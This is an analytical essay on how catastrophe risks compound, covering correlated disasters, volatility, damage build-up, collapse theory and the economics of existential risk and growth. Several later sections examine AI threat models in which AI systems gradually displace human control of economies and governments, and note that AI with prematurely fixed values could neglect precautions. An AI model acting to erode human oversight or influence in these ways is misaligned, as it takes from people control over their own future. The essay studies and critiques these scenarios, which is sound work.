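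Similar reasoning applies to different dangers in the same year. Suppose ten possible disasters each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and any of them would end civilisation. If they are independent, the yearly risk is 9.6 per cent. If one cause would bring on all ten together, the risk is only 1 per cent, just as clustering lowered the risk from Sotos's lone attackers. If governments can guard against one disaster only by neglecting the others, so that no two ever happen in the same year, the risk is 10 per cent, slightly higher than if the disasters were independent.

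Engineers call a system that fails when any one part fails a series system. *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (2025) confirms that whether such a system lasts longer with dependent parts or independent ones depends on whether the parts tend to fail at around the same time or at different times.

Shared causes are much more dangerous when a civilisation can survive one disaster but not several. Suppose each of the ten disasters would kill 500 million people, so it takes three in the same year to pass Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. The chance of at least three in one year is about 1 in 8,800 if the disasters are independent, but 1 in 100 if they always happen together.

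Both cases have an expected toll of 50 million deaths a year. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains, links between failures do not change the sum of the expected losses, but they can change the chance that severe losses happen at the same time. Someone who looks only at expected deaths would therefore miss an almost ninetyfold increase in the risk of a global catastrophe.

That calculation assumes that the deaths from different disasters simply add up. But one failure can cause another, as when a power cut stops the pumps that supply clean water, and then the death toll can be much higher than the sum. Disasters can also share a cause. A solar storm might damage power grids on several continents even if none of the grids were connected. Cutting the connections between grids would stop a failure from spreading, but it wouldn't protect any of them from the storm.

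### Shocks that multiply

The calculations so far treat a civilisation as either intact or ruined. Many shocks instead change its wealth or population by some proportion, and such changes can ruin a society whose prospects look good on average.

Suppose a society's wealth rises by 50 per cent in a good year and falls by 40 per cent in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. On average, its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. But a good year followed by a bad one leaves it 10 per cent poorer, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, it has 35 per cent of what it started with.

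If thousands of separate societies went through this, their average wealth after twenty years would be about 2.65 times its starting level, because a few lucky ones would become enormously rich. One in a million would have twenty good years in a row and end up more than 3,000 times as rich. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009) points out that someone with only one path to follow will overestimate the benefit of good luck by relying on such an average.

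The cost of smaller fluctuations is easy to calculate. If wealth rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent, it ends 1 per cent lower, which is a loss of half a per cent a year. More generally, fluctuations of size σ cost about σ²/2 a year. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, study the standard model of this process, in which a quantity has an average growth rate μ, called the drift, and random proportional changes with variance σ². The average over many copies grows at the rate μ, but in the long run a single path grows at

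g = μ − σ²/2

In their main example, μ is 0.05 and σ² is 0.2, so g is −0.05. If we measure time in years, the average grows to 148 times its starting value after a century, while the typical path falls to less than 1 per cent of where it started.

Peters and Klein also show that averaging over many copies only postpones the decline. The time that a group's average stays close to μ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling adds about the same amount of time. A civilisation spread over many regions would gain some time if the regions' fortunes were separate, but less than the number of regions might suggest.

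### Does volatility doom every civilisation?

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, argues that extinction is the default outcome for any civilisation, whatever technologies it has. Part of its argument is that small risks compound. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a century, the chance of survival is 90 per cent over 1,000 years, 37 per cent over 10,000, and 0.004 per cent over 100,000.

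The essay also recognises that a civilisation can last for ever if the infinite product of its chances of surviving each period stays above zero, but it claims that this requires a risk very close to zero "in every period". That claim is too strong, because only the later risks have to become tiny. The civilisation whose risk keeps halving has a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe in its first century, yet it has a 48 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

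The essay's other mathematical argument is that a civilisation's health changes by a percentage each year, so volatility can drive it to zero even if its average prospects improve. This is possible, but the essay misstates the formula. It defines μ as the mean of the log-returns, which are the yearly changes in the logarithm of the quantity, and then subtracts σ²/2. *Leverage efficiency* (2011) shows that the mean change in the logarithm is already the long-run growth rate of a single path, so the μ in the formula has to be the drift of the quantity itself.

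The mistake can make a growing path appear to shrink. Suppose the drift is 15 per cent and σ² is 0.2. The mean log-return is then 5 per cent, and a single path grows at 5 per cent a year in the long run. Anyone who follows the essay's definition will subtract another 10 per cent and conclude that the path shrinks by 5 per cent a year. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) gives the correct condition for the case that worries the essay's author, in which a path dies out while the average grows. This happens if the mean log-return is below zero and the average yearly growth factor is above one.

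The essay then considers fat-tailed shocks so extreme that their variance is infinite. The variance of the shocks observed so far keeps rising as larger ones arrive. If we put this rising variance into the formula and hold μ fixed, the growth rate falls without limit and ruin appears inevitable. The author admits that the formula doesn't formally apply here and offers this as an empirical regularity.

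But an infinite variance doesn't make ruin inevitable. If the mean log-return is finite, the average of the observed log-returns approaches it over time, even if their variance never settles. A civilisation with a mean log-return of 2 per cent would still grow at 2 per cent a year in the long run. The essay's formula fails at μ, its drift term. *A general methodology to price and hedge derivatives in incomplete markets* describes returns for which the mean logarithm is finite but the average return doesn't exist, because the rare gains are too large. The formula then combines a penalty that grows without limit with an undefined drift. Ruin would follow if losses were so extreme, and gains so moderate, that the mean log-return was minus infinity, but that is a much stronger assumption than infinite variance.

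Fat tails are still dangerous, because a civilisation can collapse long before its wealth or population reaches zero. Even in the standard model without them, a path that grows in the long run may first fall to some fatal fraction b of its starting level. The chance that it ever does so is

b^(2g/σ²)

With g at 0.05 and σ² at 0.2, there is a 32 per cent chance of falling to a tenth of the starting level at some point. Larger shocks would make this more likely. The other 68 per cent of paths never fall that far, because the danger shrinks quickly as they grow away from the fatal level. If g is zero or negative, every path eventually falls to that level.

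The author concedes that the argument from fat tails is too strong, because it implies that every organism and species is doomed whatever it does. The author therefore claims only that a civilisation goes to zero unless some corrective mechanism is strong enough to stop it. This is more plausible, but the mechanism may not need to be very elaborate. *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* (2013) describes processes that would shrink to nothing by multiplication alone but settle into a steady state because something is added at each step. If the society with the 50 per cent gains and 40 per cent losses also produced a fixed amount of new wealth every year, it could never end a year with less than that amount.

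After a global catastrophe no help would come from outside, but any survivors would still have sunlight, soil and much of what earlier people had written down. Whether that would be enough for them to recover depends on how badly the shocks damaged people's ability to rebuild, which the formula leaves out. The author expects the corrective mechanisms to fail because groups that spend on survival lose out to groups that don't, but calculating volatility can't establish that competition works this way.

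## How damage can build up until a small shock is enough

As damage accumulates, a civilisation becomes weaker, and a shock it would once have easily survived may destroy it. Small yearly risks can also add up to an almost certain catastrophe, but they don't weaken the civilisation in the years that pass safely.

A decade without disasters gives a damaged society time to recover, but it doesn't lower the risk of another disaster if that risk is the same every year. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover. Disasters strike them from outside at random, and they also use up their resources. Where outside disasters cause most of the harm, even a small cut in the hazard rate can make collapses much rarer, but a civilisation that is running out of a resource has to find more of it or use less.

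### Shocks and repairs

In Gabe and Shimi's model, a society that has absorbed the shock of a new technology settles into a new normal state. The technology's net effect is then rarely negative, and never as bad as the first shock. Nuclear power, for example, now causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources. Damage builds up when the next shock arrives before society has recovered from the last.

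We can turn this into arithmetic. Call the damage that a society hasn't yet repaired its load, and suppose that the society repairs a fixed share of its load each year. Half the damage from a shock is then gone after a certain time, three-quarters after twice that time, and so on. If we add up the load from a single shock over all the years it lasts, the total is

s / λ

where s is the size of the shock and λ is the recovery rate, which is about 0.69 divided by the time it takes to repair half the damage. As *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) points out, a small shock with a slow recovery can therefore do as much harm in total as a larger shock with a faster one. If f shocks arrive each year on average, the average load is

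L = f × s / λ

The table shows what happens with shocks of size 10.

| Years between shocks | Years to repair half the damage | Average load | Load just after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 58 | 63 |
| 5 | 40 | 115 | 120 |

If the catastrophe threshold is 100, the society in the last row passes it, although no shock is larger than 10. Starting undamaged, it crosses the threshold at the twenty-first shock, a century after the first. That shock is a trigger by the counterfactual test, because it would have left an undamaged society with a load of only 10.

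Gabe and Shimi worry about two trends, faster technology and weaker institutions. Faster technology raises f and weaker institutions lower λ, so their effects on the load multiply. If shocks come four times as often and repairs take twice as long, the load is eight times as high. But load has no agreed unit, and nobody has measured either trend well enough to say which row is closest to the real world.

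The load also levels off, because a society that repairs a fixed share of its damage each year repairs more in total as the damage grows, until repairs match the new damage. If shocks come every five years and half the damage is repaired in twenty, the load ends up fluctuating around 58. Frequent shocks therefore lead to catastrophe only if they are already frequent enough to push the load past the threshold, if they keep getting bigger or more frequent, or if repairs keep getting slower.

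The pace of shocks may depend on how quickly a society repairs damage. People are slow to adopt technologies they can't cope with, so a society that adapts slowly also changes slowly, and its shocks come further apart. This restraint works well when the people who adopt a technology suffer the harm it does, but badly when the harm falls on somebody else or when a company or government expects a rival to go ahead anyway.

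### When damage slows the repairs

*Resilience* (2026) points out that when an earthquake destroys a bridge, both the earthquake and the rebuilding come from outside the bridge. But a society has to rebuild itself, and the shock has also hurt the people who must do the work. A war may destroy the factories that would have made the spare parts.

Suppose the recovery rate falls steadily as the load rises, from its full value when there is no damage to zero at a load of 100. At the full rate, the society still repairs half its damage in twenty years. If a shock of size 10 comes every twelve years, the load settles into a cycle between about 36 and 46. If one comes every eleven years, the load creeps upwards for centuries and eventually passes 100.

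There is a tipping point when shocks come somewhere between eleven and twelve years apart, where a slight change in conditions leads to a completely different outcome. A single extra shock can also tip the society that gets a shock every twelve years. If an extra shock of size 20 strikes just after an ordinary one, the load rises to about 66, and after that repairs can no longer keep up with the usual shocks. An undamaged society would recover even from a shock of size 50.

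Damage can seem to be levelling off on the way to a tipping point. With a shock every eight years, this society passes the threshold on the twenty-second shock, after 168 years. For roughly the first eighty years, each shock raises the peak load by less than the one before, but after that the increases start to grow. If damage didn't slow the repairs, the load would never go above 42.

Slower recovery can warn of a breakdown, as with the buckling ruler, and *Resilience* notes that ecologists use recovery speed to measure resilience. This is harder to do for a civilisation than for a lake. An ecologist can disturb a lake slightly, time its recovery, and repeat the test the next year. Global crises are few, and a banking crash and a pandemic differ so much that comparing their recovery times may be a poor way to measure resilience.

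### The cost of solving problems

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave a reason why repairs might get harder even without a war. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less.

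For example, suppose each new layer of administration costs 10 a year. The first prevents 40 worth of harm a year, the second 20, the third 10 and the fourth 5. The fourth layer costs twice what it saves, but the four together save 75 and cost 40, so the government still looks like good value compared with having none. Yet the society has 5 a year less left over for emergencies than it had with two layers.

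Tainter's best-known case is the Western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself at first, because each new province brought in treasure and taxes. Later the empire had to defend long frontiers without new plunder, and emperors covered the cost by putting less silver in the coins. Eventually the empire had few reserves to fight off the kinds of invasion it had survived before. On this account, a society can repair all the visible damage and still grow weaker, because it keeps paying for the repairs.

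In *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the 'Great Simplification'*, Otchere (2026) applies this account to the present and suggests that industrial society's complexity may be about to force it to simplify. Supporting that claim would require comparing the resources that the latest additions to this complexity use with the benefits they bring, and the balance surely differs between, say, tax law and vaccine research. New energy sources, such as coal, have also made greater complexity possible before. And simplification needn't be a disaster. By Tainter's account, the Byzantine Empire survived losing its richest provinces in the seventh century by running a cheaper state. But a modern society has less room to simplify, because about half the world's people depend on food grown with synthetic fertiliser.

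### Failures that spread

In tightly linked systems, a small failure can cause much larger ones. Suppose ten power lines can each carry 100 units and are each carrying 80. If one fails, the other nine share its load and carry about 89 each, which they can manage. If each line had been carrying 92, the other nine would have to carry about 102 each, and they would all fail. The first failure is the same in both cases, but it spreads in the second because the lines had too little spare capacity to take the extra load.

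Another way to see this is to count how many further failures each failure causes. If the average is m, and m is less than 1, one failure leads to an average total of

1 / (1 − m)

failures, including the first. The total is 2 if m is 0.5, 10 if m is 0.9, and 100 if m is 0.99. At 1 or above, only the size of the system reliably limits the damage, just as an epidemic keeps growing when each case causes more than one other. Unrepaired damage uses up spare capacity, which raises m. A society may notice little difference while m rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and then suffer far more from a slightly larger rise.

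In August 2003, overloaded power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and within hours about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Most had it back within two days. The blackout shows how far a failure can spread through a healthy society, but also how quickly that society can recover when its equipment is intact and neighbouring regions can help.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

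Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* combines gradual damage, cascades and tipping points in four steps. AI systems cause local disturbances, the disturbances spread through the links between economies, governments and armies, feedback makes them larger, and finally society crosses a threshold beyond which it can't correct itself. In one feedback loop, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds by increasing surveillance further.

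Kasirzadeh calls the scenario set in 2040 the "perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. When the cyberattack cuts the power, markets crash and riots follow. People no longer know which news to believe, which hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

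This story is most convincing in what it implies about repair. Distrust and rivalry between blocs may do only moderate harm in ordinary years, but they slow recovery from everything else. In the load formula, they lower λ, which multiplies the damage from every shock, including those unrelated to AI.

The hypothesis still includes a trigger, so it describes a catastrophe without a decisive event rather than one without any final event.

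Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives the spread of covid from one region to the whole planet as an example. But covid is weaker evidence that societies can't recover from such shocks, because world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and had passed its earlier level by the end of 2021.

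Another objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, because nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to thresholds and early warnings. This answer is inadequate because the paper leaves it to others to set the thresholds. Until somebody does, it will be hard to tell a society that is close to collapse from one with temporary difficulties.

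*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a complementary argument that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together they will be much worse than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The harms it lists include cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, biological weapons, accidents and unemployment.

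Many of these harms are so small that adding them up would not come near a catastrophe, so they could cause one only by making each other worse. Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million. That is roughly a millionth of the world's yearly output. Some harms plausibly would make others worse. For instance, disinformation that persuades people to refuse a vaccine does far more harm during an epidemic than in a healthy year.

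Bales deliberately leaves out ways AI might reduce these harms, such as by improving defences against cyberattacks, and compares the exercise to NASA's study of how a space mission might fail. The argument is therefore a reason to take this kind of catastrophe seriously, but we can't use it to judge how likely one is. Bales also allows that the harms might themselves "constitute" the catastrophe, in which case there would be no trigger.

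### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes such a case in detail. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper argues that their need for people matters more. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they may refuse an order. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them.

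If AI systems could do nearly all this work better and more cheaply, the need for people would disappear. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't, and a government that did the same would lose influence to rival states. Nobody would have to plan the outcome, because each step would benefit whoever took it.

People might even grow richer for a time. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they live comfortably on investments or government payments while a growing share of the economy serves purposes that no human chose. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems put these resources to more profitable use. Relative disempowerment would not count as a global catastrophe by Bostrom's measure, since no one would have to die and GDP would rise. But if it were permanent, it would be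 an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost control of its future.

Attempts to solve the problem in one area can move it to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. According to the paper, the process is hard to reverse because companies, governments and culture can undermine each other as easily as they can correct each other.

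*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts this scenario and Kasirzadeh's under one heading, "gradual loss of control". It defines the category by both weakening resilience and a critical event, and its example is AI taking people's jobs until they can't afford necessities. But while society becomes fragile in Kasirzadeh's scenario, a disempowered society might be extremely stable, which would be part of the problem. Harsh governments have often fallen because they still relied on the people they mistreated, and a government run by machines might never fall for that reason.

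The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people would lose power permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone doesn't establish this, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to change the arrangement. Airline passengers, for example, hand control of the aeroplane to the pilot but keep their power over airlines. One would have to show separately that handing over authority erodes people's influence and that every realistic way of getting it back then closes.

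*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests how delegating decisions to AI might become irreversible. Selective outrage makes public debate look inefficient, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose practice in making such decisions, until they can no longer challenge the ones that AI makes. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion depends on all of them, and institutions could prevent this loss of skill by making people practise, as airlines do with pilots who mostly fly on autopilot.

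Evidence from how people use AI now is only indirectly relevant, because a person can stop using a chatbot, whereas the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* involves whole institutions and lasts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI, observes that following an AI's advice isn't disempowering in itself, but becomes so if it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements or actions that aren't really their own.

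### Whether harms use up the same reserves

The load formula adds up damage from every source, which makes sense only if all the damage uses up the same reserves, and often it doesn't. For example, social media may make teenagers unhappy, but it doesn't reduce food reserves. If the load of 115 were spread evenly over five separate systems, each with a threshold of 100, each would carry only 23 and none would be in danger.

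Money, public trust and the attention of governments are the reserves that different problems are most likely to share. In *When Societal Transformation Outpaces Institutional Correction*, von Mallinckrodt uses the mathematics of queues to show that problems a society could manage one at a time may be unmanageable together if they compete for the same capacity. Suppose a government can repair 3 units of damage a year, and each of four sources causes 10 units of damage every ten years. The government could repair the damage from any one source in less than four years. But the four sources together cause an average of 4 units a year, so the backlog grows by an average of 1 unit a year and reaches 100 units after a century.

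Here the load doesn't level off, because the amount of repair stays fixed as the damage grows. This makes a queue more dangerous than the buildup in the earlier model, but also simpler to remedy. Raising the government's capacity from 3 units to 5 would clear the backlog, however long it had grown. Von Mallinckrodt has checked the mathematics but not yet tested the theory against history.

Covid provides some evidence that one crisis can reduce the capacity to deal with others. About 25 million children missed routine vaccinations in 2021, about 6 million more than in 2019, partly because health services were busy with the pandemic. The disruption was not ruinous, however, because the same services reversed much of the decline within a few years.

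The speed of repair also depends on what was damaged. West Germany's economic output passed its pre-war level within about six years of defeat in 1945. Ireland lost a quarter of its population to death and emigration after potato blight struck in the 1840s, and still has fewer people than it did before the blight. Buildings and machines are usually quicker to replace than people, and perhaps quicker than trust, so the argument that damage builds up works best for populations and institutions.

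### Learning from shocks

The model so far also leaves out learning, since every shock is as large as the last. In the last row of the table, the load passed 100 on the twenty-first shock. If people learn enough from each shock to make the next one 1 per cent smaller, the load instead peaks at about 91 and then falls. The peak is 58 if each shock is 5 per cent smaller than the one before, and 42 if each is 10 per cent smaller.

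Some societies have learned much faster than this. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. The country went on to build thousands of shelters and train volunteers to spread warnings. Another severe cyclone killed about 140,000 in 1991, but one of similar strength in 2007 killed fewer than 5,000. In the United States, some 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. The government then began insuring deposits, so people had less reason to rush to withdraw them, and fewer than a hundred banks a year failed for the rest of the decade.

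*Do we get better or worse at adapting to change* argues that adaptation has generally sped up along with change. White phosphorus matches, invented in 1830, rotted the jaws of the workers who made them, and governments took more than 80 years to ban them widely. Radium paint, which also destroyed workers' jaws, came into use around 1914 and was gone within 56 years at most. Scientists noticed the damage to the ozone layer before it had done widespread harm. The essay's explanation is that scientists detect problems better because they now monitor so much, and people respond faster because news and supplies travel quickly.

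These examples undermine the assumption that adaptation has a fixed speed. But the essay acknowledges that they don't come from a systematic survey, and some are weak. For example, it says the world coped better with covid than with the influenza of 1918, but covid was a different virus that mostly spared young adults, whom the influenza killed in great numbers. The response to radium paint also took fifty-six years, which would be slow for anything much more harmful.

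*If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* compares AI with agriculture and industrialisation rather than with individual products. Adapting to changes on that scale has sometimes taken generations. In the early 1840s, life expectancy at birth was about 25 in Manchester, compared with about 40 in England as a whole. Industrial cities took decades to become healthy places to live. The essay acknowledges that it isn't obvious which past changes to compare AI with, and the choice matters a lot here.

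Learning is also most effective when shocks repeat. Bangladesh could prepare for the next cyclone because it would be much like the last. New technologies tend to bring new kinds of shock, so what people learned from one may help little with the next. And if Tainter is right, each new agency or rule created to apply those lessons permanently adds to the resources needed to run the society.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* for leaving out how people would resist. In both accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different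 speeds in America, Europe and China, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

This criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries along the way, and to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. The machine-breakers also failed to stop the machines. But Jedlička is right that a scenario needs a reason why people who can see the damage don't act on it. Perhaps they do act, and their actions cause new shocks. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause serious upheaval, in addition to any effects of the technology itself, and imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

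The two world wars show how differently societies can respond to similar shocks. After 1918, victors and losers quarrelled over debts and reparations, the United States stayed out of the League of Nations, and a worse war began within 21 years. After 1945, although the damage was far greater, the United States helped its allies and former enemies rebuild with grants and loans, and countries built institutions that were better at preventing another world war. Western Europe's major powers have not fought each other since.

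## Whether a richer and more capable society can bring the risk down

The Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after 1948, cost about $13 billion, or roughly 5 per cent of America's annual output at the time. A rich country could afford that. If wealth makes protection easier to pay for, the growth that makes the world more dangerous may also pay for the damping that makes it safer. The fifth premise of the pendulum argument, that damping does not keep pace, would then no longer hold.

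*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models this idea mathematically. It considers extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, which is much worse than Bostrom's threshold, but most of the reasoning would also apply to smaller catastrophes.

### Trading consumption for safety

In the model, the level of technology, A, determines how much people could consume if they took no precautions. They actually consume a share x of this and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for disease monitoring. The hazard rate is

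h = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant, α measures how fast better technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces it.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology raised to the power α, times x raised to the power β, where x is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. They simulate the case where α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the hazard doubles. If people instead keep their consumption at its old level and put the whole gain into safety, x halves, x² falls to a quarter, and the hazard halves. This strategy lowers the hazard only if β is greater than α. If α were 3, the hazard would double even if all the growth went into safety, and people could avoid catastrophe only by cutting their consumption towards zero.

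A richer society will buy more safety because it has more to lose and misses the money less. How much less depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, as in the simulation, a 1 per cent cut in consumption hurts half as much in a society that is four times as rich. A sensible government keeps spending on safety until giving up more consumption would hurt as much as the reduction in risk is worth, so in the long run the hazard halves each time consumption quadruples.

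Early on, though, people are poor enough that no sacrifice seems worthwhile, and the hazard rises with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution gets worse as a country industrialises and then improves once its people can afford to care about clean air. Their simulation starts in 1949 and puts the present in its 75th year. Its formulas give roughly this path:

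| Years from now | Yearly risk | Share of possible consumption that people keep | Consumption (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11% | 100% | 1 |
| 25 | 0.18% | 100% | 1.6 |
| 125 | 0.11% | 29% | 3.5 |
| 325 | 0.04% | 2.5% | 17 |

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever, starting now, is about 65 per cent. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because they chose today's risk to match a much-cited guess and set the parameters α and β partly to make the graph clear.

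In the last row, people are 17 times as rich as today but could be nearly 700 times as rich if they took no precautions. It is hard to imagine voters accepting this sacrifice, although they might not notice the absence of wealth they never had. In a variant of the model, people add independent safeguards to each dangerous process, and the risk falls faster with smaller sacrifices.

Survival also requires γ to be above 1. If it is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain. If it is exactly 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for the yearly risks to have a finite sum. Standard estimates lie between 1 and 2, which is encouraging. But economists get them from how people save, invest and work at today's incomes, and the model applies them to people many times richer who are deciding how to avoid extinction.

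Some evidence suggests that richer societies care more about safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with the data. Spending aimed specifically at existential risk is still tiny. Ord put it at about $100 million a year in 2020, or a little over a dollar for every million dollars of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what societies give up to reduce existential risk, because it omits regulation and measures people take mainly against smaller disasters.

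### Why faster growth can be safer

A state risk persists for as long as society stays at a given technological level. Rival nuclear arsenals, for example, carry some chance of war every year until something changes. Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage, with a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, before it reaches safety. If the stage lasts a hundred years, the chance of getting through is 61 per cent. If faster progress shortens the stage to fifty years, the chance rises to 78 per cent.

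Stopping technological development would be the worst choice here, because the world would keep today's risk forever. Going back wouldn't help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world returned to 1924 might be safer for a while, but would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

If no safe stage lies ahead, a temporary burst of growth does not change whether catastrophe eventually happens, although it may make it happen sooner. Sensible policy makes a safe stage more likely. It also leads people who expect a richer future to take more care now, because they have more to protect.

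A brief burst of growth helps only a little. In the simulation, leaping ahead by ten years raises the chance of survival from 65 to 65.7 per cent. The long-run pace of growth matters far more. With the simulation's numbers, any steady percentage growth gives some chance of surviving for ever, but catastrophe would be certain if growth slowed so that technology increased only as the fifth power of time.

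A short forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objects that the argument depends on where we are on the curve. If the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better. Suppose today's risk is 0.01 per cent a year, and going through the dangerous stage ahead would leave only a 14 per cent chance of reaching permanent safety. A world that stood still would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and its chance of survival would take about 20,000 years to fall to 14 per cent. Standing still would then be the better choice for someone who cares mostly about the next few hundred generations, though not for someone who cares only about surviving for ever.

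### When the invention itself is the danger

A transition risk comes once, with the move to a new level of technology. In Bostrom's urn, where each ball is an invention, the danger comes from drawing a ball, so a world that stopped drawing would be safe. To include this kind of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on the pace of invention, raised to a power ζ. If the pace doubles, the yearly risk is 2^ζ times as high, but the same inventions take half as long. Without any safety policy, the total risk from them therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1).

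The table shows how briefly doubling the pace changes the total risk from a given set of inventions. The last column uses the simulation's values of β and γ and assumes that the government is already paying for safety.

| ζ | No safety policy | Best safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls by half | Falls by half |
| 1 | No change | Falls by 43% |
| 2 | Doubles | Falls by 34% |

When ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk however many others arrive at about the same time, so faster invention only brings the danger forward. When ζ is 2, each invention is more dangerous if others arrive at about the same time, perhaps because nobody has time to study one before the next arrives.

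The last column looks almost too good, and it depends on the model's assumption that one sacrifice protects against everything happening at the time. Running two risky experiments together therefore requires less sacrifice than running them one after the other. The assumption is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new viruses, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work, but not for protective equipment, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous. Goff, in *Scale and Existential Risk*, therefore goes too far in reporting that faster progress improves the odds in all cases.

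The real world presumably has both kinds of risk. Suppose the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year and the transition risk is 0.4 per cent a year at today's pace, rising with the square of the pace. If the dangerous stage would take a hundred years at today's pace, the yearly risks add up to 50 per cent. At half the pace, the stage takes two hundred years at 0.2 per cent a year, which adds up to 40 per cent. At a quarter of the pace the total is back to 50 per cent, and at double the pace it is 85 per cent. The safest course in this example is to go at half today's pace. If the state risk were 0.4 per cent and the transition risk 0.1 per cent, the safest course would be to go twice as fast as today.

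The later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. That rate could still be lower than the present one, so 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, is wrong to infer from this that caution should never involve slowing growth.

### When policy falls short

So far, technology and protection have sped up together. But if protection depends on things that growth doesn't speed up, such as trust between governments, faster growth can be fatal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example, to which we add numbers. Suppose the danger from technology starts at 1 per cent a year and grows with the square root of time, while slow improvements in institutions divide it by the square of time. The chance of surviving for ever is then about 97 per cent. If technology speeds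 up so that the danger grows with time to the power of 1.5, and institutions improve no faster, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 14 per cent and the chance of lasting for ever is zero.

Goff notes that the model treats technology as a single quantity, so it leaves out the choice of which technologies to develop first. Favouring defensive technologies could reduce the risk more than any change in the overall speed of development.

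The model also has a single government that weighs everybody's interests. Suppose that 20 equal countries each create a twentieth of the risk and care only about their own people. Each pays the full cost of its safety measures but gets only a twentieth of the benefit. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the countries start paying for safety about 110 years later than the single government would. The yearly risk peaks at about 1.6 per cent instead of 0.18 per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever falls from 65 per cent to about 2 per cent.

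Governments may well be neglecting even their own citizens' interests. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion well over ten years, about 0.06 per cent of world consumption, would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least a twentieth. If the estimate is even roughly right, governments are passing up a very good investment, and a lack of wealth may not be the reason.

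*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a danger specific to AI. If powerful AI systems have their values fixed before people realise that rising consumption increases the risk of extinction, those systems may underestimate the risk and never take the precautions a richer society would have wanted.

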